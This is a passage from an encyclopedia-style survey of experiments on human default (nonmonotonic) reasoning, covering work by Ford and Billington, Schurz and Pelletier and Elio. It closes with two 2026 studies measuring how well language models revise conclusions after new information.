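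These results suggest that the rules bear some resemblance to how people reason. But Pfeifer and Kleiter's comparison requires premises with probabilities, so their experiments do not show that people reason well when the premises have none.

Marilyn Ford and David Billington reported much less encouraging results in *Strategies in Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2000). They set their problems in an invented story about life on another planet so that participants could not rely on what they knew about real animals. The problems mixed strict rules ("all") with rules that allow exceptions. Participants found them very difficult, and none reasoned consistently throughout. Ford and Billington concluded that designers should aim to help people with this kind of reasoning, which they do badly, rather than model systems on how people reason.

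Schurz reached a more favourable conclusion in *Non-Monotonic Reasoning from an Evolution-Theoretic Perspective* (2005). He argued that living things and their products follow laws with exceptions because evolution shaped them, so evolution should also have made people good at reasoning with such laws. In his own experiment, people's intuitive inferences agreed well with the basic patterns of System P, including the pattern that a more specific default overrides a more general one.

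Ford disputes that specificity is what guides people. In later studies she found that what matters is whether they notice how strong each argument is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her point that the order of strict and defeasible steps affects this strength. Suppose a reasoner wonders whether a certain member of a club can read music, and has two arguments:

- Most members are violinists, and all violinists can read music.
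- All members live in the town, and most people in the town cannot read music.

Violinists and townspeople are not subclasses of each other, so specificity does not decide between the arguments. But the first argument is stronger, because its premises guarantee that most members can read music, while the premises of the second could be true even if every member can. In Ford's studies, people who saw such differences could answer sensibly where specificity did not settle the question. The same strategy works for penguins, since "penguins do not fly" is directly about penguins, while "all penguins are birds, and most birds fly" could be true even if no penguin flew.

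The two sides disagree more about how people reach their answers than about the answers themselves. The materials may explain part of the difference in results. Ford found that people did better when they already knew which class was a subclass of the other, as they do with penguins and birds but not with creatures on an invented planet. People's success with familiar examples may therefore depend partly on what they know about the animals.

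How much human practice should count is also debatable. Pelletier and the psychologist Renée Elio argue that default reasoning has no standard of correctness apart from what people do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they found that explanations play a large part in how people treat exceptional cases. Designers have good reason to copy how people reason if they want a program to understand ordinary speech. If they want reliable predictions, they also need to know how often people's conclusions are right, which agreement with System P does not measure.

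### Language models

Two 2026 studies gave similar problems to language models, though neither included the newest ones. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested ten open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Every model chose correctly at first. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority. When this changed the right answer, the models were correct 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate also had the highest score, so the right answer stayed the same, they were correct only 46.7% of the time. Reasoning briefly before answering raised this figure to 74.5%.

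In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) found the opposite error in most of the nine models they tested. They used invented words so that the models could not rely on facts about real birds. When new information defeated a default conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model withdrew the conclusion only 3.5% of the time. Qwen3-32B had a similar bias, which almost disappeared in its extended-thinking mode.
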